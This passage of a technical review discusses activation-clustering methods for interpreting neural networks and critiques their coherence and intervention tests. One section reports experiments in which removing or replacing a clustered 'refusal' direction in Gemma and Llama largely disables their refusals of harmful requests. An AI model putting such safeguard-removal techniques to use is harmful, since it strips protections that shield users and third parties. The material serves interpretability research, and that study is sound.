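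A 2026 experiment put clusters and sparse autoencoder features through the same test. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute an activation vector for each token at every layer. The procedure was:

1. Take 50,000 documents from a public collection, drop those shorter than 512 tokens, and cut the rest off at that length.
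2. Run them through Qwen and record the activation vector at layer 20 for every token except the first in each document. This gives nearly 25 million vectors.
3. Subtract the average vector from each one and scale the results to length 1, so that only direction matters.
4. Run k-means with k = 64 on a random million of these vectors.
5. Split each cluster in two with k-means, then split the halves, and so on for five rounds. This gives 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 clusters.
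6. Assign all the vectors to the nearest of the 2,048 centroids.

The result is a tree, like those of Sejnowski and Rosenberg and of Elman, but built from the top down. Many of the first 64 clusters were easy to name, such as those of adjectives, place names and drug codes. One cluster of nouns divided into physical things and abstract or social ones. The physical nouns then divided into objects and spaces, and the abstract or social ones into concepts and groups. Other splits made less sense. For example, when a cluster of verbs divided, "is", "was", "are" and "be" each appeared on both sides.

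Different uses of the same word sometimes fell into separate clusters. One cluster contained "in" after a verb, another "in" at the start of a sentence, and a third "in" in medical texts. Grouping tokens by spelling could not have separated these uses.

For the coherence test, the researcher took the 20 examples nearest each centroid, each a highlighted token with up to 25 tokens on either side. In each trial, the researcher gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 examples, one drawn from a single cluster and the other containing one example from each of 20 other clusters. The model had to identify the set from a single cluster, so guessing would give 50%. The researcher ran 500 trials at each of six levels of the tree, and 500 more with the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer.

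The judge was correct about 97% of the time for clusters and 79% for the autoencoder's features. It was nearly perfect even with 64 clusters, and finer clusters improved the score only slightly. This is surprising at first, because 64 clusters have to cover everything in the documents, while the autoencoder's 65,536 features could be much more specific.

The researcher pointed out a likely reason. Each set contained the top 20 examples, but the number of candidates differed enormously:

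| Source of the examples | Number of groups | Average candidates per group | Share of candidates in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First level of the tree | 64 | About 161,000 | 0.01% |
| Last level of the tree | 2,048 | About 5,000 | 0.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65,536 | About 39 | 51% |

The figures for the last level depend on the total number of candidates being the same as at the first. The judge saw only the most central examples of a typical cluster, but about half of the available examples of a typical feature, including weak ones of the kind that Paulo and Belrose found harder to interpret. The clusters therefore had a large advantage even at the last level, so the experiment can't show that they are more coherent than features. A fairer comparison would draw the same share of examples from each group, or draw them at random.

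The test was also easy because a judge could sometimes answer without understanding the contexts, for example when all 20 highlighted tokens in one set were "in" and those in the other set were a mixture. Sorting tokens by spelling, without a neural network, would produce groups that pass.

The researcher also tried changing the activations, a technique called activation patching. A prompt goes through the model as usual until layer 20, where a new vector replaces the last token's activation vector:

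a′ = m + ‖a − m‖ × c/‖c‖

Here a is the original vector, m is the average over the dataset, and c is the centroid of the chosen cluster. The new vector lies in the direction of the centroid from the average, at the same distance from the average as the original. Qwen then continues the text using the new vector.

In the first example, the prompt was code ending in "import java". Qwen normally continued with the name of a Java library, ".io.InputStream". The researcher replaced the last vector using a cluster that mostly contained the token "org" from similar lines of code. Qwen then continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", which belongs after "org", and its next line imported "org.junit.Test". In the second example, the prompt stopped mid-sentence, after "was". When the new vector came from a cluster of full stops, Qwen produced a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

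In both cases, Qwen continued as though the last token had been a typical member of the cluster. Unlike the judge's scores, this is evidence that the later layers can use the centroid's direction. But there were only two examples, with no success rate over a larger set of clusters. The patch also replaces nearly everything that layer 20 encodes about the token, so the activation vector of any ordinary "org" might have had the same effect, in which case the clustering added nothing. The researcher called the combined results compelling evidence that clustering had discovered features useful to the model, but that claim is too strong for the thousands of clusters whose effects nobody tested.

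### Easy to name but unused by the network

A high coherence score means that the displayed members of a cluster have something in common that people or language models can recognise. The network may still make no use of it. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 10 for red shapes and 0 for blue ones, and the second is 1 for circles and 0 for squares. The network's output depends only on the second unit. Four shapes give these vectors:

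| Shape | Activation vector | Cluster | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (10, 1) | A | Circle |
| Red square | (10, 0) | A | Square |
| Blue circle | (0, 1) | B | Circle |
| Blue square | (0, 0) | B | Square |

With k = 2, the best k-means split is by colour, which gives a sum of squared distances of 1, compared with 100 for a split by shape. Everyone would name the clusters "red" and "blue" and spot an intruder immediately. But changing a shape's colour would never change the network's output, and knowing its cluster wouldn't help anyone predict that output.

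Sparse autoencoder features have the same problem. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that features are usually described using only the texts that activate them, so a description can be accurate even if the feature has no influence on the model's behaviour. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) measured how much selecting good features from each autoencoder improved researchers' ability to steer a model's output, and compared this improvement with the autoencoder's interpretability score. The rank correlation was −0.07, so the more interpretable autoencoders were no more useful for steering.

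Results for clusters are more mixed, because judges do not always prefer the clusters whose removal affects the model most. Garg and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the starting values for CLVQ-VAE's list of vectors. Starting from ordinary k-means most often produced the concepts whose removal damaged predictions most, but language-model judges slightly preferred a variant that compares only the directions of vectors. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods in several settings. In one setting, judges ranked k-means clusters first even though removing them changed the model's confidence least. The judges agreed only weakly with one another in that setting, and k-means usually ranked lower in the others.

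## Tests that remove, insert or replace what a cluster stands for

The network in the last example classifies shapes without using their colour, but a poor choice of pictures could hide this. If every circle were red and every square blue, the "red" cluster would predict the answer "circle" perfectly. Painting one circle blue would show that the network wasn't relying on colour, because its answer would stay the same. A correlation between a cluster and an output can come from the data alone. An intervention changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, so any difference in the output must come from that change.

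### Necessary and sufficient

A concept is necessary for an answer if the network can't give the answer without it. It is sufficient if the network gives the answer whenever the concept is present, whatever else is missing. Suppose a photograph shows a police van with lettering, wheels and a blue light. The table shows how two tests on the lettering would turn out under each of three rules the network might have learned.

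| The network answers "police van" if it sees | Erase the lettering | Show only the lettering | The lettering is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering and wheels | Answer changes | Some other answer | Necessary |
| Lettering or a blue light | Answer stays | "Police van" | Sufficient |
| Lettering | Answer changes | "Police van" | Both |

Under the "or" rule, erasing only the lettering or only the light has no effect, so testing one concept at a time might lead someone to conclude that the network uses neither. Erasing several concepts together avoids this mistake, but the result applies to the whole set, not to each member.

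### Erasing and restoring ACE's concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested sets of concepts on 1,000 random validation images from the 100 classes they had analysed. They segmented each image as before and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples were most similar in activation space. They then removed concepts from the images, starting with the one that TCAV ranked highest, and recorded how accuracy fell. In a second test, they added concepts in the same order and recorded how accuracy rose.

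Adding the top five concepts brought accuracy back to about 80% of its original level. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. Together, the five concepts were sufficient for most images and necessary for most images, but these figures don't show that the network needed any particular one.

For comparison, they also added and removed concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance. If removing five random concepts had done as much damage as removing the top five, the ranking would not have reflected importance. But this control matches only the number of concepts, not their size. A wheel might fill 5% of a photograph and the side of a van 40%. If the top five concepts cover more of the picture than five random ones, removing them will do more damage even if the network uses every part equally.

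The segments also overlap, because ACE segments each image three times. Erasing a large segment that shows the side of a van also erases the lettering on it, so the effect of one concept can include the effects of others. Removing the same area in every condition would make the comparison fairer.

Images with pieces missing are also unlike the training images. The network might misclassify a van with five holes in it because of the holes, or recognise the van from the outline of a hole. This makes the removal result harder to interpret than the insertion result. Unfamiliar images should generally make a network less accurate, so it's more impressive that five concepts on their own restored most of the accuracy.

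Ghorbani and colleagues went further and destroyed the arrangement of the parts by pasting examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. They made 100 such images for each class. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time (the paper prints 0.001%).

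Scattered jerseys were enough for the network to recognize "basketball", and scattered patches of zebra skin were enough for "zebra", so the network doesn't need the parts to be in their usual places for these classes. For the classes at 40% or below, the network failed to recognize most of the stitched images, so those four concepts weren't sufficient without the rest of the picture or its layout.

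The clustering's contribution is less clear. Four pieces chosen at random from photographs of zebras would often show stripes too. A comparison with images stitched together from random segments of the same class and total area would show how much the clusters and their ranking add.

### Rebuilding activations without changing the prediction

Researchers can change the activations instead of removing parts of the photographs. ICE and CRAFT, for example, rebuild each activation vector from a few concepts. If the network then gives a different answer, the concepts have left out something it uses.

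A rebuilt vector can be very close to the original and still change the answer, as Bhusal and colleagues point out. In the shape example, a red circle has the vector (10, 1). Suppose the network answers "circle" when the second number is above 0.5. Rebuilding the vector as (9, 1) gives a squared error of 1 and leaves the answer alone. Rebuilding it as (10, 0.4) gives a squared error of only 0.36 but turns the answer into "square". For small errors, the change in the network's scores is approximately:

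h(a′) − h(a) ≈ ∇h · (a′ − a)

Here a is the original vector, a′ is the rebuilt one, and ∇h gives the rates at which the scores change with each number in the vector. An error matters a lot in a direction where the scores change steeply, and not at all where they are flat. Ordinary factorization gives priority to directions in which the activations vary a lot, such as colour in this example, regardless of how they affect the scores.

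Bhusal and colleagues' method, FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction), adds a penalty for changing the predictions. It looks for matrices U and V without negative entries that minimise:

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. In the second, p is the list of class probabilities the network outputs from the original activations, and q is the list it outputs from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p. It equals the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes and is 0 when the two lists are identical. The weight λ sets how much this penalty counts.

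Suppose the network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 and "horse" 0.1, and the rebuilt activations change these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. "Zebra" is still the top answer, but FACE penalises the loss of confidence.

The program adjusts U and V in small steps and sets any negative entry to zero after each step. The network stays the same throughout.

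The paper also uses Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that the absolute differences between p and q add up to at most √(2 × KL). In the example, they add up to 0.6 and the limit is 0.67. The inequality holds for any two lists of probabilities, including those from ICE and CRAFT, so FACE has a lower limit only if it achieves a lower divergence.

Bhusal and colleagues compared the three methods on ten ImageNet classes, five classes from COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and four attributes, such as grey hair, from CelebA (photographs of celebrities). Every method used 25 concepts per class. The table gives the results for the network ResNet-34. The deletion score is higher when accuracy falls quickly as the most important concepts are removed from the activations. The insertion score is higher when accuracy returns quickly as those concepts are added to a blank vector.

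| Dataset | Method | Rebuilding error | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.632 | 0.883 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.894 | 0.971 |
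| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.365 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.604 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.635 | 0.971 |

ICE rebuilt the activations most accurately on all three datasets, but it changed the predictions most on ImageNet and CelebA. In another test, Bhusal and colleagues used COCO photographs of trains that the network had classified correctly. The network still classified all of them correctly with FACE's rebuilt activations, but only 40% with CRAFT's.

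FACE had the lowest divergence and the best deletion and insertion scores in every setting tested. It also ranked concepts differently from CRAFT. For rabbits, it ranked body fur first, while CRAFT ranked the head first.

However, the penalty may not be what improved the ImageNet results. Bhusal and colleagues tried many values of its weight λ there, and the average divergence, which the penalty was meant to reduce, was 0.302 for every value from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is practically the same as no penalty. None of the heavier penalties lowered the divergence, which rose to 0.420 at λ = 0.1 and 1.744 at λ = 100,000.

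The main ImageNet experiments gave the penalty a weight of only 10⁻⁵, so FACE's advantage there might come from other differences between the methods, such as the starting values or the optimiser. The evidence for the penalty is stronger on CelebA, where the best weight was about 100,000 and FACE cut the divergence to a fifth of CRAFT's.

Bhusal and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether people can understand FACE's concepts. Concepts that preserve a model's prediction may not be recognisable to people.

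### Removing a cluster's direction from a language model

Yu and colleagues used a similar test on clusters of activations in language models. Their method, VQLC (Vector Quantized Latent Concepts), works much like CLVQ-VAE and uses 400 learned vectors. They compared it with k-means and LACOAT, which uses hierarchical clustering. LACOAT stores the distance between every pair of tokens. It needed about 300 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens and exceeded the 512 gigabytes available before reaching 300,000. VQLC needed about 50 gigabytes for 300,000 tokens.

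To test a concept, they took the activation vector h that represents a whole text, found the concept vector v assigned to it, and removed v's direction:

h′ = h − ((h · v)/‖v‖²) v

In the earlier zebra example, the leg in short grass had the vector (6, 4), and the "stripes" centroid was (10, 0). Removing the stripes direction leaves (0, 4), which represents only grass. If the network relies on stripes, its answer should change.

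The first version of the paper, from February 2026, measured how much this reduced the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the activations. A later revision reported the drop in confidence and the share of predictions that changed. The table gives the revised results for k-means on AG News, a collection of news stories on four topics.

| Model | Drop in confidence | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
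| RoBERTa | 0.718 | 83% |
| BERT | 0.504 | 34% |
| LLaMA | 0.010 | 35% |

The gap between RoBERTa and LLaMA could partly come from their training. Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa and BERT further on the news topics, but only prompted LLaMA. Training on four topics favors a last layer that sorts texts into four groups, so a centroid there may nearly coincide with a topic. LLaMA's last layer is used to predict the next word from a vocabulary of thousands, and the topic may be a small part of what it encodes. The February results fit this account, since removing the k-means direction lowered the simple classifier's accuracy by 67 percentage points with RoBERTa's activations and by 11 with LLaMA's.

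The removal changed 35% of LLaMA's predictions, about the same share as for BERT, although LLaMA's average confidence fell by only 0.010 and BERT's fell 50 times as much. If LLaMA gives "business" a probability of 0.255 and "world" 0.250, a drop of 0.010 for "business" is enough to change the answer. BERT's confidence could fall from 0.99 to 0.49 without changing its answer. Increases in confidence for some texts could also cancel out decreases for others. The change in average confidence is therefore a poor way to compare models that start with very different levels of confidence.

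RoBERTa's high score has a problem similar to that of area in ACE's tests. The activation vectors of language models tend to point in roughly the same direction, so a centroid contains much that all texts share. Suppose business stories have the vector (10, 1) and sports stories (10, −1). Removing the sports direction from a business story takes away 96% of the vector's squared length, even though the story has nothing to do with sport. A large effect could therefore show only that the network needs most of its activation vector.

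Yu and colleagues suggest that k-means places its centroids in dense regions, where removing a direction can do a lot of damage even if the direction has no clear meaning. In one RoBERTa example, a story about a swimming race, the k-means cluster consisted mainly of punctuation and words such as "to".

Their comparison with sparse autoencoders on Qwen provides some evidence for this. They removed each text's most active autoencoder feature in two ways. Setting the feature to zero changed only 0.6% of predictions on AG News and 1.5% on toxic comments. Removing the average activation vector of all tokens assigned to that feature changed 39% and 11%. The averages seem to carry far more information than the features, although film reviews showed no such difference (3.3% and 2.1%). Removing the centroid of a different cluster of similar size would help separate the effect of removing a concept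 from that of damaging the vector.

### One pass through the activations

Rumbelow introduced Exemplar Partitioning in May 2026. It subtracts the average activation before clustering, which removes much of what all the vectors share, and its tests include a control of the kind just described. The procedure is:

1. Take a sample of activation vectors, subtract their average from each, and scale the results to length 1.
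2. Calculate the distances between pairs of these vectors, based on the angle between them. Choose a percentile, such as the 1st or the 10th, and use the distance at that percentile as the threshold.
3. Go through a large collection of text and process each new activation vector in the same way.
4. If the vector is within the threshold of an existing exemplar, add it to the nearest exemplar's region. Otherwise, make it the exemplar of a new region.
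5. Stop when a whole batch, typically 16,384 vectors, produces no new exemplar.

After that, every activation vector belongs to the region of its nearest exemplar. The user doesn't choose the number of regions, but a lower percentile gives a smaller threshold and more regions. An exemplar never moves once chosen. Rumbelow preferred fixed exemplars to centroids because an average of many activations may not resemble any real one, and because a moving centroid can drift towards the overall average and absorb most of the data.

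The drawback is that the result depends on the order in which the vectors arrive. The two lists from the introduction to k-means show when this matters. The table uses a threshold of 2 and ordinary distance.

| Order of arrival | Exemplars | Final regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 9, 10, 11 | 1 and 9 | 1–3 and 9–11 |
| 3, 2, 1, 11, 10, 9 | 3 and 11 | 1–3 and 9–11 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 and 4 | 1–2 and 3–6 |
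| 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4 | 3 and 6 | 1–4 and 5–6 |

The order doesn't change the groups when there is a gap between them, but it moves the boundary when the values are evenly spaced. Rumbelow found something similar in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, where large and compact regions were the most repeatable across five different orders. Matching exemplars from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 (1 means the same direction) in the fifth of regions that Rumbelow's measure rated most stable, and 0.59 to 0.62 in the least stable fifth.

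Building 5,796 regions at layer 20 with this method took 3.6 million tokens, about a thousandth of the 4 billion used to train the sparse autoencoders in the comparison.

Rumbelow's detection test used 500 named concepts from the AxBench benchmark. Labelled examples determined which region to use for each concept, and that region's exemplar then served as the detector on new texts.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
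|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, one feature fixed in advance | 0.755 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, chosen from 5,796 regions | 0.881 |
| Sparse autoencoder, chosen from 16,384 features | 0.911 |
| Classifier based on which words a text contains | 0.931 |

The comparison with 0.911 is the fairer one because both methods could use labels to choose the best detector, while the entry at 0.755 could not. A revised version of the paper reports the higher score of 0.937 mentioned earlier. But the word-based classifier's result shows that a detector can do well on this benchmark without revealing anything about the network, since that classifier doesn't use Gemma's activations.

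The regions overlapped only partly with the autoencoder's features. At layer 12, Rumbelow compared the tokens in each region with those that most strongly activated each feature. About one in five of 203 regions had a good match (an F1 score above 0.5). Only 6.7% of the features tested were matched by a much finer set of 20,295 regions. Rumbelow suggests that clustering finds directions where activations are dense, while autoencoders find directions that are useful for reconstructing those activations, and that their results overlap where both conditions hold.

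### Removing refusal and adding it back

For the main intervention, Rumbelow built regions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests to the chat version of Gemma. A program searched Gemma's replies for phrases typical of refusals, and Rumbelow identified the region with a high share of refused requests. Rumbelow then removed the direction of that region's exemplar at layer 20 while Gemma answered 50 new harmful requests.

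Gemma normally refused 98% of these. In the best run at the 12th percentile, it refused 2%. The table shows how the refusal rate changed for different orders of arrival. Two settings have only three completed runs.

| Percentile | Number of regions | Change in refusal rate in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 373–395 | 0, −0.10, 0, 0 |
| 10 | 308–317 | −0.64, −0.98, 0 |
| 12 | 189–207 | −0.74, −0.96, 0, 0 |
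| 16 | 113–118 | −0.74, −0.96, −0.12, 0 |
| 18 | 82–94 | 0, 0, −0.12, 0 |
| 20 | 74–77 | −0.02, 0, −0.12 |

Six of the 22 runs cut refusals by more than half, and 11 had no effect. Every run used the same requests and network, so the order of arrival alone could determine whether the intervention worked.

The purest regions often gave the worst results. In the successful runs, the region typically contained 365 to 459 requests, of which Gemma had refused 66% to 83%. Many failures came from smaller regions in which it had refused at least 98%. Rating the clusters by how well their members belonged together would therefore have favoured the ones that failed. Rumbelow attributes this to exemplars near the edge of the group of refusals, which can collect a very pure set of neighbours while pointing in a poor direction for removing refusal.

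As a control, Rumbelow removed the direction of a region with hardly any refusals, choosing the one most similar to the refusal region in size and compactness. This had no effect in any of the 19 runs where such a region existed, which is good evidence that removing just any common direction doesn't stop refusals. But the match in size can't have been close in the successful runs, because the refusal region held well over half of the 600 requests.

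Rumbelow then added the exemplar's direction to the activations for harmless requests. At strengths of 50 and 100, nothing changed. At 200, Gemma repeated the word "I" or began apologies such as "I'm so sorry" without properly refusing. At 400, it produced only "I I I". Rumbelow concludes that the direction is necessary for refusal but not sufficient. The successful removals support the claim that it is necessary for these requests, but Gemma might refuse by another route in different situations. The additions could also have failed because adding one fixed vector at every position is too crude a way to produce a normal refusal.

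In the revised paper, Rumbelow instead replaced the part of each layer 14 activation vector that lay along the directions of the harmful regions with the average position of the harmless ones. A language model then judged whether the replies complied with harmful requests.

| Intervention | Gemma complied | Llama 3.1 8B complied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Remove the harmful directions | 0% | 34% |
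| Remove harmless directions | 0% | 0% |
| Remove random directions | 0% | 0% |
| Replace harmful with harmless | 88% | 91% |

Removing the harmful directions didn't make Gemma comply at all, although refusals fell in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different layers and sets of directions, and they measured different outcomes. The earlier one counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense, while the later one required a reply that did what the user had asked. Replacement may work better than removal because it leaves the activations in a position that is common in the network, whereas removal may leave them in one that has never occurred before. The random control used the same number of directions, but Rumbelow notes that it may have removed a smaller part of each vector.

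### Direction and cluster membership

ACE's tests change pixels, and the tests on language models change activations along a direction. Neither kind of test changes only an input's cluster. Suppose two exemplars lie at right angles, and two activation vectors of length 1 lie between them, at 44 and 46 degrees from the first exemplar. The two vectors belong to different regions, but removing the first exemplar's direction changes them by almost the same amount, subtracting a component of length 0.72 from one and 0.69 from the other.

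Rumbelow also compared two directions from the same refusal region, the exemplar and the average of the members. Their cosine similarity was about 0.94, but removing the exemplar's direction reduced the refusal rate by 0.4 to 0.6 more than removing the average did. If the exemplar lies exactly along the direction that the network uses, removing the average leaves 1 − 0.94², or about 12%, of the signal. Rumbelow suggests that this was enough for Gemma to keep refusing most requests. Since the members were the same, the difference must come from the choice of direction, not the grouping.

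The Qwen patches came closer to testing the effect of cluster membership, because they moved a vector to another cluster's centroid, but they also replaced almost everything else in the vector. A more direct test would move an activation vector a short distance across the boundary between two clusters, then make equally long moves within each cluster. If crossing the boundary changed the output no more than the other moves did, the boundary itself would have no special effect on the output, even if the direction between the clusters had a large one.

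## Whether the clusters come from the network, the data or the algorithm

Before testing whether the boundary between two clusters affects a network's output, it helps to know whether the boundary comes from the network, the data or the clustering algorithm. Suppose an image network's activations include a cluster of fur patches. The network may have learned to treat fur alike. Or the patches may have such similar pixels that almost any processing would keep them together. Or the activations may be spread out evenly, and k-means split off a region that happened to contain a lot of fur. Each explanation has a control that could rule it out.

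| Possible source | Control | The source is ruled out if |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Cluster the activations of the same network with random weights | The same cluster appears anyway |
| The data | Cluster the inputs directly, without a network | The cluster disappears |
| The algorithm | Use an algorithm that can leave points ungrouped, or cluster artificial points that have no groups | The cluster survives the first test, or looks far more distinct than anything in the second |

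Chen and colleagues ran the data control when they clustered raw pixels and found much less of the poison.

### Word categories from counting

Elman's network separated nouns from verbs, but a few years later Finch and Chater obtained similar categories without a network, as Thornton (1994) describes in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*. They took a large collection of messages from electronic discussion groups and counted how often other words appeared before and after each common word, within runs of five words. They then clustered words with similar counts.

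Four sentences show why this works: "the dog runs", "the cat runs", "a dog sleeps" and "a cat sleeps". "Dog" follows "the" once and "a" once, and comes before "runs" once and "sleeps" once. "Cat" has the same counts, so the distance between the two words' counts is zero. "Runs" and "sleeps" also match, since each follows "dog" once and "cat" once. Clustering the counts puts the nouns in one group and the verbs in another.

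Thornton, at the University of Sussex, concluded that analyses like Elman's mainly describe the text that a network was trained on, not the network. Finch and Chater concluded more mildly that such networks succeed in picking up the statistics of that text. Both conclusions can be right, because a network's clusters may accurately describe what it has learned about the statistics of English, even if researchers could have found the same categories more easily by counting.

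The comparison was also looser than a proper control, because Finch and Chater used real messages whereas Elman used short invented sentences, and Thornton gives no figure for how closely the categories agreed. A stricter test would count neighbouring words in Elman's own sentences. Any distinction that appeared in the network's tree but not in the counts would then need another explanation.

### Clusters before any training

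*The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) tested recurrent networks, which feed their hidden values back in at the next step, as Elman's did. Earlier researchers had trained such a network on the Reber grammar, a small artificial language from psychology experiments, and attributed the clusters they found to training. Kolen ran an untrained network with two hidden units and random weights on every Reber string of up to eight letters. The activations still formed clear clusters according to the last two letters. In this grammar, these letters determine which letters can come next, so the clusters looked like knowledge of the grammar.

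A network with one hidden unit shows where such clusters come from. Suppose the letter A multiplies the unit's value by 0.3, while B multiplies it by 0.3 and then adds 0.7. If the value starts anywhere between 0 and 1, it ends up in one of four separate ranges, whatever letters came earlier:

| Last two letters | Range of the hidden value |
|---|---|
| AA | 0 to 0.09 |
| BA | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| AB | 0.70 to 0.79 |
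| BB | 0.91 to 1 |

Each letter shrinks the differences left by earlier letters, so the most recent ones dominate. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive a general limit. If every input symbol multiplies distances by at most C, where C is below 1, and two sequences end in the same r symbols, their activation vectors lie at most

Cʳ × √N

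apart, where N is the number of hidden units. With 16 units, C = 0.5 and ten shared symbols, the limit is 4/1,024, or about 0.004. Researchers commonly start training with small weights, which make the network shrink distances in this way.

Tiňo and colleagues also built a predictor from the clusters. They grouped the hidden activations with k-means, counted which symbols followed each cluster, and used the counts to predict new sequences. When the network is untrained, this predictor is effectively a Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from the last few. The clusters can therefore predict well even when the network has learned nothing, so Tiňo and colleagues recommend always comparing a trained network with predictors of this kind.

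The feedback connections create these clusters, so they don't come from the data alone. Testing an untrained network is therefore a different control from using no network. Kolen's argument covers only recurrent networks, and he accepted that cluster analysis might be justified for networks without feedback, such as NETtalk.

Researchers have since run the same control on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, using sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the features get similar automatic interpretability scores whether the transformer is trained or has random weights. The 97% that a language model scored on Qwen's clusters needs the same comparison with an untrained network. Even an untrained transformer computes a token's activation vector partly from the token itself, so clusters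 containing only the word "in" would probably appear there too.

### Leaving some inputs out

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, rejected k-means because nobody knows in advance how many concepts a layer contains. They used HDBSCAN instead. For ImageNet networks, the procedure is:

1. Run 1% of the 1.2 million training images through the network and record the activations of one layer.
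2. Average each channel over all positions in the image, so that a dog on the left and a dog on the right give similar vectors. A channel is the grid of values that one of the layer's filters produces.
3. Divide each channel by its largest absolute value, since the next layer's weights could cancel out any difference in scale.
4. Cluster the vectors with HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of five. Take the smallest clusters, at the tips of its tree, to get specific concepts and not broad ones.
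5. Rank the clusters by persistence, which measures how long a cluster holds together as the algorithm demands denser groups.

In a late layer of one ImageNet network, a cluster contained people holding fish. Bäuerle and colleagues found that almost all the training photographs for "tench", a kind of fish, showed someone holding one, so the network may have learned the setting instead of the fish. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the first layer already separated 1s that leaned left, stood straight or leaned right. Eight machine-learning practitioners mostly gave the same names to the clusters they were shown.

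Inputs that HDBSCAN treats as noise don't appear in any pattern, and Bäuerle and colleagues didn't report how many there were. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the method in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* and applied it to ResNet-50 with the recommended settings. Between 73% and 95% of the images ended up in no cluster.

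A clustering that omits at least 73% of the images gives a poor overview of them. Its clusters are more credible than the same number from k-means, because the algorithm could have left their members out. But with a minimum cluster size of five, some may have formed by chance. Running the same procedure on artificial points without groups would show how many chance clusters to expect.

### A continuous band in a radio receiver

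Tuononen and colleagues focused mainly on DeepRx, a network that takes in a radio signal and estimates which bits the transmitter sent. They simulated the signals, so they knew the conditions behind each one. These included the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the strength of the signal compared with the noise, in decibels (dB), and the delay spread, which measures how far apart in time the signal's echoes arrive.

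They clustered the activations for 40,000 signals with the 2022 method and with a refined version that describes how each channel's values are distributed, instead of only averaging them. They also let HDBSCAN choose broader clusters, to leave fewer signals unclustered. The 2022 method put 38,373 signals in one cluster and 13 in two others, and left the rest unclustered. The refined version put 33,063 in one cluster and between 5 and 14 in each of seven others. On a scale from −1 to 1, cluster separation scored 0.06 with the 2022 method and 0.01 with the refined version.

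The large cluster did not correspond to a particular kind of signal. The SNRs in the simulation were spread evenly from −10 to 25 dB, which gives an average of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 35/√12, or 10.1. In the cluster of 38,373, the average and standard deviation were also 7.5 and 10.1.

But the activations did have a structure. When Tuononen and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions using UMAP, the points formed a continuous band from low to high SNR. With the refined version, the band split into two branches at higher SNRs. UMAP can distort shapes, so one plot would be weak evidence, but the same ordering appeared in plots of unprocessed activations from two other layers. A gradual ordering also makes sense physically, because conventional receivers adjust gradually to noise rather than switching between separate modes at thresholds.

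K-means would have cut the band into pieces. If the activations were spread evenly along a straight line from −10 to 25 dB, k = 5 would give five groups, each 7 dB wide, with average SNRs of −6.5, 0.5, 7.5, 14.5 and 21.5 dB. People could easily name them, from "very noisy" to "very clear". The groups would correctly show that the network represents SNR, but wrongly suggest that it sorts signals into kinds. Changing k from 5 to 6 would move the boundaries from −3, 4, 11 and 18 dB to about −4.2, 1.7, 7.5, 13.3 and 19.2 dB. With k = 2, the average silhouette score would be about 0.63, although the line has no gap.

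A single large cluster can still be useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs. Tuononen and colleagues tested 4,790 signals with a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds, above the 300 in DeepRx's training data. The refined version assigned only two of them to a cluster, compared with 79% of ordinary test signals. They tried only this one kind of unfamiliar signal.

### The same images, different training

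If the images and the algorithm stay the same and only the training changes, any difference in the clusters must come from the network. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) made this comparison in *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*. Their method, NAVE, uses k-means to group the activation vectors from different positions in an image, usually into five clusters, so each cluster marks out a region of the image.

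They measured how well the regions matched objects that people had marked with boxes. For each image, they picked the cluster that best matched the marked boxes. They counted it as correct if the overlap between its box and an object's box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together. Picking the best cluster raises the scores, so they scored SLIC, the pixel-grouping algorithm that ACE uses, the same way. The table gives the share of correct matches on two photograph collections. ViT-Small and ViT-Base are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and compute an activation vector for each.

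| Network | Training | VOC12 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SLIC) | None | 46.0% | 38.5% |
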